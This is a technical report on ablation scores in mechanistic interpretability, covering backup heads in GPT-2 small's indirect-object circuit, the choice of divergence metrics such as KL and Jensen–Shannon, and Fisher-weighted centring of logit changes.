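# Reference distributions in ablation-based scores of model components

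## What ablation scores measure and why backup components escape them

Ablating part of a neural network means replacing that part's output with a fixed or sampled value, often zero. An ablation score measures how much the network's output changes as a result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks through the workings of their internal parts, use ablation largely to decide which parts need explaining, since a part looks irrelevant if ablating it changes nothing.

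That inference fails for backup components, whose effect on the output grows when some other component is removed. How badly it fails depends on choices that an ablation score alone doesn't show, including how to measure the size of an output change and which other components have already been removed. Direct evidence on these choices is thin, and much of it comes from a single 2026 preprint on conditional co-ablation (CoAx), a method that scores every component twice, once in the unmodified model and once without a chosen set of other components. The preprint's main test case is one circuit in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

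### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 small has 50,257 possible tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues write this step as xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), where xᵢ is the stream that arrives at layer i and cᵢ is that layer's contribution.

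GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) and one MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of the stream's contents at those positions, passes the result through learned matrices and adds it to the stream at the current position. A head "attends" to a word when it gives that word's position a high weight. Heads are usually labeled by layer and index, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

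After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a gap of 1 always means a factor of about 2.72, whatever the other tokens' logits are.

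Because attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, ablating one is a well-defined operation. It replaces the head's output with another vector and lets everything downstream run as usual. The resulting change in the logits combines the loss of the head's own output with the response of every later component to the altered stream. When that response compensates for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair.

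### Two choices that share the word "reference"

Ablating a head replaces its output with another value, and there are several conventions for choosing that value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random. Zero ablation gave noisy results in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the standard test case for backups. The researchers suspected that later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing removes. They instead used averages over what they called a reference distribution of prompts.

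The choice of replacement affects more than noise. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement can damage the model's performance in two ways. It deletes the information the component conveyed about the input, which is the effect an ablation should measure. It can also insert false information, or combinations of values that later layers never received in training, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. On the test case of Wang and colleagues, the damage under that constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage under zeros and 33.0% of the damage under the mean. On Li and Janson's account, most of the damage from zero ablation there is therefore spoofing. The choice also changes how components rank. Li and Janson compared rankings against one obtained by replacing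 each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation.

Measuring the damage also requires a rule for reducing two lists of 50,257 logits, one from the original run and one from the altered run, to a single number. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, and they note that other researchers compare them with the correct labels. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, set roughly five to ten heads to zero in two reasoning models and counted solved problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, the smaller model's score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, while the larger model's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. To find candidate heads earlier in the study, they used a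 much finer measure, typically the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean output and an altered one, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

"Reference" can mean either the collection of activations that supplies the replacement value or the output distribution against which an analyst measures the change. These choices are independent. Whether an analyst replaces a head's output with zeros or with resampled activations, they can weight the resulting logit changes by the probabilities of the unmodified model (the clean distribution, p0) or by those of a model that has already lost some heads. The weights matter because the effect of a logit change depends on the token's probability. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 raises its probability to 0.73, but the same change to a token with probability one in a million barely affects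 the output. In this report, "reference output distribution" always means the distribution used for measuring, and "replacement value" refers to the other choice.

### The indirect-object task and its eight backups

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that break off just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name here is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing name is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues measured success by the answer margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the competing one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averages 3.56, and the model puts the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The margin needs no reference output distribution because it uses only two of the model's 50,257 logits.

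They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some early heads detect that one name occurs twice, and other heads steer later heads' attention away from that name. In the last step, name-mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the names before it and copy the one they attend to.

The researchers found these heads using path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to the logits with what it sends on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, held the other heads at their original outputs, and recorded the change in the margin. The margin dropped sharply when they did this for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, the three primary name-movers. It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, so those two heads normally reduce the correct name's margin.

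Each class of head in the circuit has several members, which made the researchers wonder whether they had missed any. They removed all three primary heads at once by replacing their outputs with averages, and the margin fell by only 5%. They then ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that previously had little direct influence were now the main contributors. From these they kept the eight that belonged to no other class and changed the margin by more than 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

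The eight are a mixed group:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like the primaries.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- 11.2 prefers the subject's name and writes in its favour.
- 9.7 attends to the second mention of the subject and writes negatively.

This list has obvious weaknesses as a standard for testing detection methods. It applies a convenient cutoff to a continuous quantity. It also excludes head 10.7 because that head already had a class, although its effect on the margin turned from negative to positive once the primaries were removed, and a good detector of backups might well flag it. The labels also come from an experiment that removed the primaries, which somewhat favors any score that does the same. Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backups makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, which is more reassuring about the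 circuit than about the labels. However, there is no better-known set, and the CoAx preprint treats these eight heads as the true backups.

Researchers have not settled why the model has backup components. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found layers compensating for one another in models trained without dropout.

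### Joint removal against the sum of single removals

The current version of the CoAx preprint repeats the knockout with zeros as replacement values and one sentence template instead of the original study's fifteen. The margin on its prompts is 2.57 with the model intact and 2.29 with the three primary heads knocked out. At a margin of 2.57, the correct name is about 13 times as likely as the competing one, and at 2.29 it is still about 10 times as likely. The heads that the circuit analysis identifies as responsible for the final answer therefore seem nearly dispensable.

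Removing the backup heads as well changes the result. For three groups of heads, the table gives the sum of the drops in the margin from removing each head alone, then the drop from removing the whole group together.

| Heads removed | Sum of single removals | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within either group, the single effects add up to roughly the joint effect, or slightly more. Across the two groups, the joint effect is much larger than the sum. Removing all eleven heads lowers the margin by 1.30, which is almost twice the sum of the separate effects and 4.6 times the reduction from removing the primaries alone. This leaves a margin of 1.27, reducing the correct name's advantage to a factor of about 3.6. For random sets of the same size, the joint effect roughly equals the sum, so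 removing eleven heads at once does not by itself explain the excess.

In a toy model of this effect, head A adds 2 to the margin, head B adds nothing while A is working but 1.8 when A is absent, and head C never adds anything. Removing A alone lowers the margin by only 0.2, because B then adds 1.8. Removing B or C alone doesn't change the margin. The effects of removing A and B separately therefore sum to 0.2, but removing both lowers the margin by 2. Ranking the heads by single removals puts B level with C, even though B can replace nine tenths of A's contribution and C can replace none of it. A's score also understates its contribution, because it includes only the part that B doesn't replace.

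Unlike the backups in the toy example, the real ones are not fully dormant. In the table above, removing one of the eight alone has an average effect of about 0.05. An effect that small is easy to miss among the effects of heads that have nothing to do with names. A large effect from removing some other head alone also doesn't show whether that head would take over from a missing one.

Removing heads in groups from the start could get around the problem, but there are too many groups to try them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but more than nine quadrillion sets of eleven. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked whether their circuit was complete. That test in principle requires trying every subset of the circuit, so they resorted to sampling. It takes less computation to fix one set in advance, the primary set S, remove it, and then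 score the remaining heads one at a time. The analyst has to supply S, which for this circuit means the three name-movers that the earlier work had found.

### How to grade a ranking

An ablation score ranks the candidate heads. The common way to compare scores is by the ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of their rankings. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true backup ranks above a randomly chosen other component. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets 0.5 on average.

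Suppose five heads, two of them backups, are ranked from the top as backup, non-backup, backup, non-backup, non-backup. Pairing each backup with each non-backup gives six pairs. The first backup outranks all three non-backups and the second outranks two, so five of the six pairs are in the correct order and the ROC-AUC is 0.83. On the indirect-object circuit, the ranking excludes the three primaries because the analyst supplied them. That leaves 141 candidates, of which 8 are backups and 133 are non-backups, giving 1,064 pairs.

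Because there are only eight backups and 133 other heads, the ROC-AUC can be high even when none of the top eight heads is a backup. Suppose a score put eight irrelevant heads in the top eight places and the eight backups directly below. Each backup would still outrank 125 of the 133 other heads, so the ROC-AUC would be 0.94. A high value means that the backups rank near the top as a group, but a separate count is needed to show how many are in the first few places.

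The CoAx preprint removes each of the 141 candidates on its own from the unmodified model and ranks them by the size of the effect. This ranking separates the eight documented backups from the other candidates with a ROC-AUC of 0.603, not far above the 0.5 expected from a random order.

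## The output distribution against which a change is measured

Researchers rank heads by the size of their effects, using several measures of the difference between the clean distribution p0 and the distribution q that the model produces after an ablation. Measures that compare whole distributions agree up to a constant factor when the change is small, but when it is large they can rank the same two components in opposite orders, because each uses a different reference distribution.

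### What each measure counts

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean distribution is

KL(p0 ‖ q) = Σᵢ p0ᵢ ln(p0ᵢ / qᵢ)

The formula averages the logarithm of each token's probability ratio, weighted by the clean probabilities, so p0 is the reference. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows when the ablation takes probability away from tokens that were likely, but it depends very little on where that probability goes. For example, if an ablation lowers every token's probability by a tenth and gives the freed 10% to a word whose clean probability was one in a million, KL(p0 ‖ q) is 0.105. It would be practically the same if the 10% had gone to another very unlikely word.

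The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p0) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / p0ᵢ), uses the ablated distribution as the weights. In the same case it is 1.06, ten times as large, because one time in ten the ablated model produces a token that the original model almost never would. If that token's clean probability had been one in a thousand, the reverse divergence would be 0.37. However, when an ablation makes a formerly plausible token nearly impossible, that token adds almost nothing to the reverse divergence, because its weight is nearly zero.

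Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p0 + q)/2:

JS(p0, q) = ½ KL(p0 ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between p0 and q is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. It penalises both tokens that ablation makes unlikely and tokens that it newly makes likely.

Cross-entropy against the true next token in the text is −ln q for that token. The reference distribution puts all its weight on that token, so the score doesn't change if an ablation only moves probability among the other 50,256 tokens. The change in cross-entropy can also be negative, since a model sometimes does better after losing a part, as the larger of Park and colleagues' reasoning models did on the AIME. KL(p0 ‖ q) is the average rise in cross-entropy when next tokens are drawn from p0. Reporting KL from the clean output therefore treats the original model's predictions,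 including its mistakes, as the truth.

The answer margin needs no reference distribution, but it misses changes to every token except the two names. If an ablation pushed the word "the" far above both names, the model would stop completing the sentence with a name, yet the margin might not change. This matters for backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the CoAx preprint (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the difference between the two names accounts for less than 1% of the magnitude of each documented backup's effect.

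### Two ablations in opposite orders

In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the clean distribution p0 is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and ablation A flattens it to q = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). For KL(p0 ‖ q), the first token contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) = 0.529, and the other two contribute 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = −0.080 each, for a total of 0.368.

Ablation B sharpens the same distribution to (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001). This exaggerates the effect of removing a head like 10.7, which normally lowers the probability of the correct name. In the table, the first token is both the true next token and the correct answer, and the second is the competing answer.

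| Measure | Reference | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p0 ‖ q) | clean distribution | 0.368 | 0.527 |
| KL(q ‖ p0) | ablated distribution | 0.511 | 0.104 |
| Jensen–Shannon | average of the two | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Change in cross-entropy | true next token | +0.588 | −0.105 |
| Change in answer margin | none | −2.20 | +6.32 |

KL from the clean distribution ranks B above A because B makes two tokens with a combined clean probability of 10% 500 times less likely. The reverse KL is five times larger for A than for B, because after ablation B the model almost always produces the first token, which was already the most likely. Jensen–Shannon divergence also ranks A first.

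The three divergences have no sign, so they can't distinguish an ablation that hurts the answer from one that helps it. Cross-entropy and the margin can, and B improves both, but only if the first token is the right one. If the text had continued with the second token, A would have lowered cross-entropy by 1.61 and B would have raised it by 6.21.

### Why KL has no slope at the clean output

The KL divergence from the clean output behaves in an unusual way near its starting point, and a short derivation shows how. Let z be the logits of the altered model, so that q = softmax(z) and ln qᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Substituting this into the definition gives

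KL(p0 ‖ q) = Σᵢ p0ᵢ ln p0ᵢ − Σᵢ p0ᵢ zᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

At the clean logits z0, q equals p0, every probability ratio is 1, and the divergence is zero.

For the slope, differentiate with respect to one logit, zₖ. The first term is a constant. The second contributes −p0ₖ, and the third contributes exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qₖ. So

∂KL/∂zₖ = qₖ − p0ₖ

At the clean output this is zero for every token.

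For the curvature, differentiate qₖ − p0ₖ once more. The derivative of qₖ with respect to its own logit is qₖ(1 − qₖ), and with respect to another logit zₗ it is −qₖqₗ. At the clean output these second derivatives form the matrix

F = diag(p0) − p0 p0ᵀ

where diag(p0) has the clean probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution. For p0 = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) its first row is (0.09, −0.045, −0.045) and its second is (−0.045, 0.0475, −0.0025). Each row sums to zero, so adding the same amount to every logit costs nothing.

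For a small logit change v, the divergence is about ½ vᵀFv. Multiplying out vᵀFv gives Σᵢ p0ᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ p0ᵢvᵢ)², which is the variance of the logit change weighted by the clean probabilities. The Fisher magnitude is the average of this variance over inputs.

Because the slope is zero, attribution patching fails when the metric is KL(p0 ‖ q) and the starting point is the unmodified model. Researchers often use this method because running a model once per component takes a lot of compute. They run the model once, compute the gradient of the metric with respect to each component's output, and multiply it by the change that an ablation would make to that output. By the chain rule, each gradient is a product that includes the factor q − p0, which is zero for every token in the unmodified model. Every estimated effect is therefore exactly zero, whatever the prompt or the replacement value, even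 for a component on which the whole answer depends. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence also give estimates of zero, because they too are at their minimum when q equals p0.

Several methods avoid this problem. The answer margin has a non-zero slope at the clean output, and Gong and colleagues use it as the metric for the gradient methods they compare with CoAx. An analyst can also take gradients at partly ablated states, where q already differs from p0, or estimate the second-order term directly. CoAx performs every ablation instead of using gradients.

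### How far the quadratic estimate holds

Ablation A illustrates how quickly ½ vᵀFv becomes inaccurate as the logit change grows. The logit gap between the first token and each of the others is ln 18 = 2.890 before the ablation and ln 2 = 0.693 after it, a change of 2.197. Since only differences between logits matter, we can assign the whole change to the first token. The variance under p0 is then 0.90 × 0.10 × 2.197² = 0.434, and half of it is 0.217. The true divergence is 0.368, so the estimate is 41% too low. Using the ablated distribution as the reference replaces 0.90 × 0.10 with 0.50 × 0.50 and gives an estimate of 0.603. At a tenth of the logit change, the clean-reference estimate is 0.00217 and the true value is 0.00230, an error of 6%.

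The estimates are worse for ablation B. The estimate is 1.80 with p0 as the reference and 0.004 with q, while the true KL(p0 ‖ q) is 0.527. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 450 for the same logit change.

These errors arise because the curvature changes along the way. Draw a straight line from the clean logits to the ablated ones, and let α run from 0 to 1 along it. At every point, the second derivative of the KL along the line is the variance of v under the distribution at that point, Var_α(v). Adding up these contributions gives two exact formulas:

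KL(p0 ‖ q) = ∫₀¹ (1 − α) Var_α(v) dα

KL(q ‖ p0) = ∫₀¹ α Var_α(v) dα

The two directions of KL therefore add up the same variances and differ only in which end of the line gets more weight. In ablation A, the variance rises steadily from 0.434 to 1.207. Both divergences lie between the two quadratic estimates, and KL(p0 ‖ q) is the lower of the two divergences because it gives more weight to the clean end. If the logit change is small, the variance is nearly constant and the two directions give nearly the same value. Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about a quarter of either KL, so all three rank components in nearly the same order.

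A real ablation adds a second source of error. Gong and colleagues point out that gradually scaling down a head's output need not move the logits along a straight line, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the altered stream. In one experiment, they removed the three primary name-movers in four equal steps and recorded the answer margin. This margin is a difference of two logits, so it would fall by equal amounts if the logits moved along a straight line. It started at 2.583 and fell by 0.081, 0.061, 0.043 and 0.041, with more than a third of the total drop in the first step. A gradient at the clean state would have overestimated the full effect here, even though the margin has no zero-slope problem.

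For this reason they don't claim that half the Fisher magnitude equals the KL of an ablation. They run the full ablation, observe the logit change, and measure its size with F fixed at the clean output. This is a sensible use of the matrix, but the derivation from KL only motivates the score and doesn't guarantee that it ranks large effects as KL would. In the three-token example, both the score and KL(p0 ‖ q) rank B above A, but B's score is more than eight times A's, while its KL is 1.4 times A's.

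Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, makes a similar distinction in work on adding noise to a model's internal vectors to protect users' text. Bell uses the quadratic expansion to design small amounts of noise but measures the KL directly when deleting whole groups of directions from a middle layer's vector. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, deleting the 128 directions to which the output is most sensitive locally produced a KL between 0.06 and 0.20 nats, while keeping only those directions and deleting the rest produced a KL between 5 and 10 nats. Local sensitivity alone would suggest the opposite order, although the KL also depends on how far the vector extends in each direction. In the GPT-2 family, deleting the most sensitive directions produced the larger KL. These results don't directly test how KL grows with the size of an ablation. A direct test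 would require scaling a component's output down in steps and checking whether the KL quadruples each time the removed fraction doubles.

### What happened when researchers changed the metric

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the standard comparison, and its procedure reverses the direction of ablation. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small an indirect-object sentence corrupted by replacing the second mention of the subject with the other name, then restored one head's output to its value on the original sentence. They scored the recovery by the probability of the correct name, the answer margin, and the reduction in KL from the clean output. The zero-slope problem doesn't arise because the procedure starts from the corrupted run, where q differs from p0. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations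 from the average over all heads.

The metrics mostly agreed on this test. Each detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. They disagreed on the two heads that work against the correct answer. The margin and KL detected both, but probability missed head 11.10.

Probability missed head 11.10 because the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted sentences, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. A head needed an effect below about −0.027 to count as detected, and 11.10 scored −0.022. In a harsher test that replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability started at 0.0005. Probability missed both harmful heads in that test, while the margin still detected them.

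An ablation study can run into the same limit from above. If the correct name has a clean probability of 0.99, removing a head that suppresses it can raise that probability by at most 0.01, however much the logits change.

The metric also affected where a computation seemed to take place. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs on prompts that ask for a fact about a named subject. They measured the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect by the first metric and the middle tokens did by the second.

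They recommend the logit difference, mainly because subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the effect of a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head matters to the model but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. They also consider KL reasonable because it covers the full output. The choice depends on the aim, since an analyst who wants to know how the model picks the name should ignore that head, while one who wants to know which parts the model can lose should count it. Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and restored activations instead of removing them, so the numbers don't apply directly to ablation scores.

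More recent comparisons are incidental to other work. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained two versions of GPT-2 small, one on ordinary text and one with deliberate disturbances to its inputs. Elimadi compared them using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into a larger set of more specific features, and used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the answer margin. On the indirect-object task, the model trained with disturbances needed 276 features to account for 90% of the total effect, and the other needed 343. The order was the same for all three autoencoders trained on each model. Elimadi also zeroed each feature and measured the KL over the whole output. The order was the same overall but reversed for one of the three autoencoder seeds. The metric may not explain this difference,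 because the method also changed from estimating effects with gradients to removing features.

Gong and colleagues provide a cleaner case, because they applied two metrics, margin and KL, to the same interventions. They removed the primary name-movers plus eight further heads, and measured how far the result was from removing the primaries plus the eight documented backups. The reference for the KL is thus the output of another damaged model. Eight heads chosen by a gradient method matched this target better by KL than the heads that CoAx ranked ninth to sixteenth (1.02 against 1.38), but worse by margin (2.70 away against 2.03).

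Different metrics can also agree, at least on coarse differences. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads or larger modules in four models by how much information they carry jointly with others. Removing the highest-ranked parts first changed the output more, as measured by KL, than removing parts in random order. Adding noise to the top quarter also lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random parts did. These comparisons are between large groups of components, whereas a search for eight particular heads among 141 depends on much finer differences.

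### The argument for Jensen–Shannon divergence

Several recent papers prefer Jensen–Shannon divergence to KL. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument in *IHDec*, a study of which parts of a prompt a chatbot follows. They delete one part, such as the system prompt, and measure how far the next-token distribution moves. They ablate text instead of model components, but the measurement problem is the same. They argue that ablation has no direction, so choosing either the original or the ablated distribution as the reference is arbitrary.

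Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, but it still measures both distributions against a reference, the mixture m, which changes with every ablation. On a given prompt, KL(p0 ‖ q) compares the output after ablating any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with the same p0, whereas Jensen–Shannon divergence uses a separate mixture for each head. The mixture is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) for ablation A and roughly (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) for ablation B, and neither the original model nor the ablated one produces it.

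The mixture is the distribution of a token drawn by flipping a fair coin to choose between the original and the ablated model, then sampling from the chosen model. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the token gives about the coin flip, so it is a good measure of how easily an observer could tell the two models apart. But an ablation score is usually meant to measure what the original model loses without one of its parts, and the natural reference for that is p0. Researchers tend to treat the original model as the reference even when they use Jensen–Shannon divergence. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) scores attention heads by Jensen–Shannon divergence and interprets low values as closeness to the clean run.

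The stronger practical argument for Jensen–Shannon divergence is that it has an upper limit. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's outputs with and without cues about the user's identity. A token from a culturally specific film title can be likely in one condition and have almost no probability in the other, which can make KL divergence arbitrarily large. Such tokens account for much of the measured divergence. In the high-divergence cases that the researchers inspected, the top 20 tokens contributed over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens.

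KL can become large enough for a few prompts to dominate an average. Liu and colleagues say it becomes infinite when an ablation removes all probability from a token, but a softmax output gives every token some probability, so this can happen only through rounding.

However, the limit also means that Jensen–Shannon divergence barely changes when a token that is already nearly gone is suppressed further, which is a drawback for ranking components with strong effects. If ablation B had pushed the two minor tokens to one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, KL(p0 ‖ q) would have risen from 0.527 to 0.987, while Jensen–Shannon divergence would have risen only from 0.035 to 0.036.

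Liu and colleagues also appeal to the error rate of the best possible classifier for guessing which model produced a given token. They write that Jensen–Shannon divergence is a lower bound on this error. As worded, this is false for distributions with no overlap, where the divergence is 0.693 and the error is zero. They are right that a small divergence guarantees that the two models are hard to tell apart, but a small KL guarantees this too. In ablation A, the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions with a given KL can be, guarantees an error of at least 27% from the Jensen–Shannon value and at least 29% from KL(p0 ‖ q).

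Jensen–Shannon divergence has a clearer advantage when there is no natural baseline, such as when comparing the outputs of two models that have each lost a different head. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on speeding up text generation by comparing a small model's predictions with a large one's, notes that the square root of the divergence is a true distance. The distance between two outputs is therefore never more than the sum of their distances to a third, which is not true of KL. Values from different papers may not be directly comparable because the logarithm base can differ. *AdaSD* uses base 2, which gives the divergence a maximum of 1, and on that scale the value for ablation A changes from 0.102 to 0.147.

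## Centring logit changes and weighting them by probability

The Fisher magnitude centres a logit change by subtracting the same value from every entry, then weights each squared entry by the token's probability under the reference output distribution. A score that skips either step, or subtracts a value that doesn't match the weights, can rank components quite differently.

### Which value to subtract

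Adding a constant k to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(k). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

exp(zᵢ + k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + k) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Ablating a head can cause a shift like this if the head was writing in a direction that shifts all the logits equally. The probabilities stay the same, but the vector of logit changes can be very long. If an ablation adds 1 to each of GPT-2 small's 50,257 logits, the squared length of that vector is 50,257.

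Researchers commonly subtract one of two means from the logit changes. The plain vocabulary mean gives every token equal influence. McGrath and colleagues use it in their study of the Hydra effect, as do Rushing and Nanda (2024) in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Gong and colleagues instead use a mean weighted by the clean distribution p0 in CoAx. Subtracting either mean removes a shared shift completely, because adding k to every entry raises both means by k.

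For any other change, the two means can differ a lot. Nearly all of the 50,257 tokens are implausible continuations of a given sentence, and they dominate the plain mean. Suppose that an ablation adds 2 to the logits of half the vocabulary, and that these tokens have a combined clean probability of one in a million. The plain mean rises by 1, so the centred logit of the correct token falls by 1, even though its probability barely changes. The weighted mean rises by only 0.000002.

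A token's log-probability is its logit minus ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A small logit change v changes the subtracted term by about Σⱼ p0ⱼvⱼ, the weighted mean of v. Subtracting the weighted mean from v, unlike subtracting the plain mean, therefore gives approximately the change in each token's log-probability. An entry of 0.01 after this centring means that the token has become about 1% more likely.

### Why the mean has to match the weights

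Let p be the weights, m = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ the mean under those weights, and c the value subtracted. Split each entry into two parts, vᵢ − c = (vᵢ − m) + (m − c), and square it:

(vᵢ − c)² = (vᵢ − m)² + 2(vᵢ − m)(m − c) + (m − c)²

Now take the weighted sum over all tokens. The middle term vanishes, because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean add up to zero. What remains is

Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − c)² = Var_p(v) + (m − c)²

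With p0 as the weights and c = m, the last term is zero and the sum is the variance that defines the Fisher magnitude on one input. Any other c makes the result too large by (m − c)². Weighting without centring sets c = 0, so the excess is m², which depends on shared shifts because adding k to every logit change adds k to m. Weighting by p0 and centring on the plain mean removes shared shifts but leaves an excess whenever the plain mean differs from m.

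An unweighted squared length treats all tokens equally, so the matching value to subtract is the plain mean. By the same identity, subtracting the p0-weighted mean instead adds the squared difference between the two means once for every token in the vocabulary.

The table shows these versions for four logit changes in a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In the first three rows, a single token's logit rises by 1, and the rows differ only in that token's clean probability.

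| Logit change | Squared length | Plain mean subtracted, no weights | Weighted mean subtracted, no weights | Weights only | Weights and weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on a token with probability 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 40,707 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| +1 on a token with probability 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 12,564 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| +1 on a token with probability 0.000001 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
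| +1 on every token | 50,257 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 40,707 arises because the weighted mean of the first change is 0.9, so centring gives the token itself an entry of 0.1 and each of the other 50,256 tokens an entry of −0.9. The −0.9 entries reflect a real effect, since making a likely token likelier lowers the probability of every other token. But the other tokens share only 10% of the probability, and without weights they account for almost all of the score.

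Only the full Fisher magnitude ranks the change to the token with probability 0.5 above the change to the token with probability 0.9. This is the right order if the aim is to measure how much the output moves, because the same rise in the logit takes a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 but one of 0.9 only to 0.96. Weighting alone reverses the order. Centring on the weighted mean without weighting the result also reverses it, and makes the change to the 0.9 token score more than three times as high as the other.

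Weighting by probability also makes it practical to compute the score on only part of the vocabulary. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues use only the 4,096 tokens with the highest clean probability, after rescaling those probabilities to add up to 1. The discarded tokens could affect the score only if they had appreciable probability or their logits changed enormously. An unweighted length would depend heavily on how many tokens the analyst kept.

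### How much the full operation helps in finding backups

Gong and colleagues compared four versions of the measure on the indirect-object circuit. Each version ranks heads by signed growth, which is the size of a head's effect after the primary name-movers are removed minus its size in the intact model. For the eight documented backups, the plain squared length gave a ROC-AUC of 0.905, centring alone 0.903, weighting alone 0.909, and both together 0.941.

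One would expect this pattern from the identity, with little or no benefit from doing only half the operation. Even so, the plain length scores 0.905, far above the 0.603 that the Fisher magnitude reaches when it ranks heads by their effects in the intact model alone. Comparing two states of the model therefore matters much more here than how one measures the size of a logit change.

The remaining gain, from 0.905 to 0.941, corresponds to about 38 of the 1,064 pairs of one backup and one other head. On average, each backup moves ahead of about five more of the 133 other heads, though one or two backups could account for the whole gain.

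The full score's higher ROC-AUC could be due to chance. Gong and colleagues report a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.885 to 0.986 for it, obtained by recomputing the ROC-AUC on random resamples, and the three weaker versions' values all fall inside this interval. The difference could still be real, because all four versions rank the same heads and their errors are probably correlated. A paired test would account for this correlation, but the preprint reports such tests for several other comparisons, not this one. It also doesn't report the spread across prompt samples for the three weaker versions.

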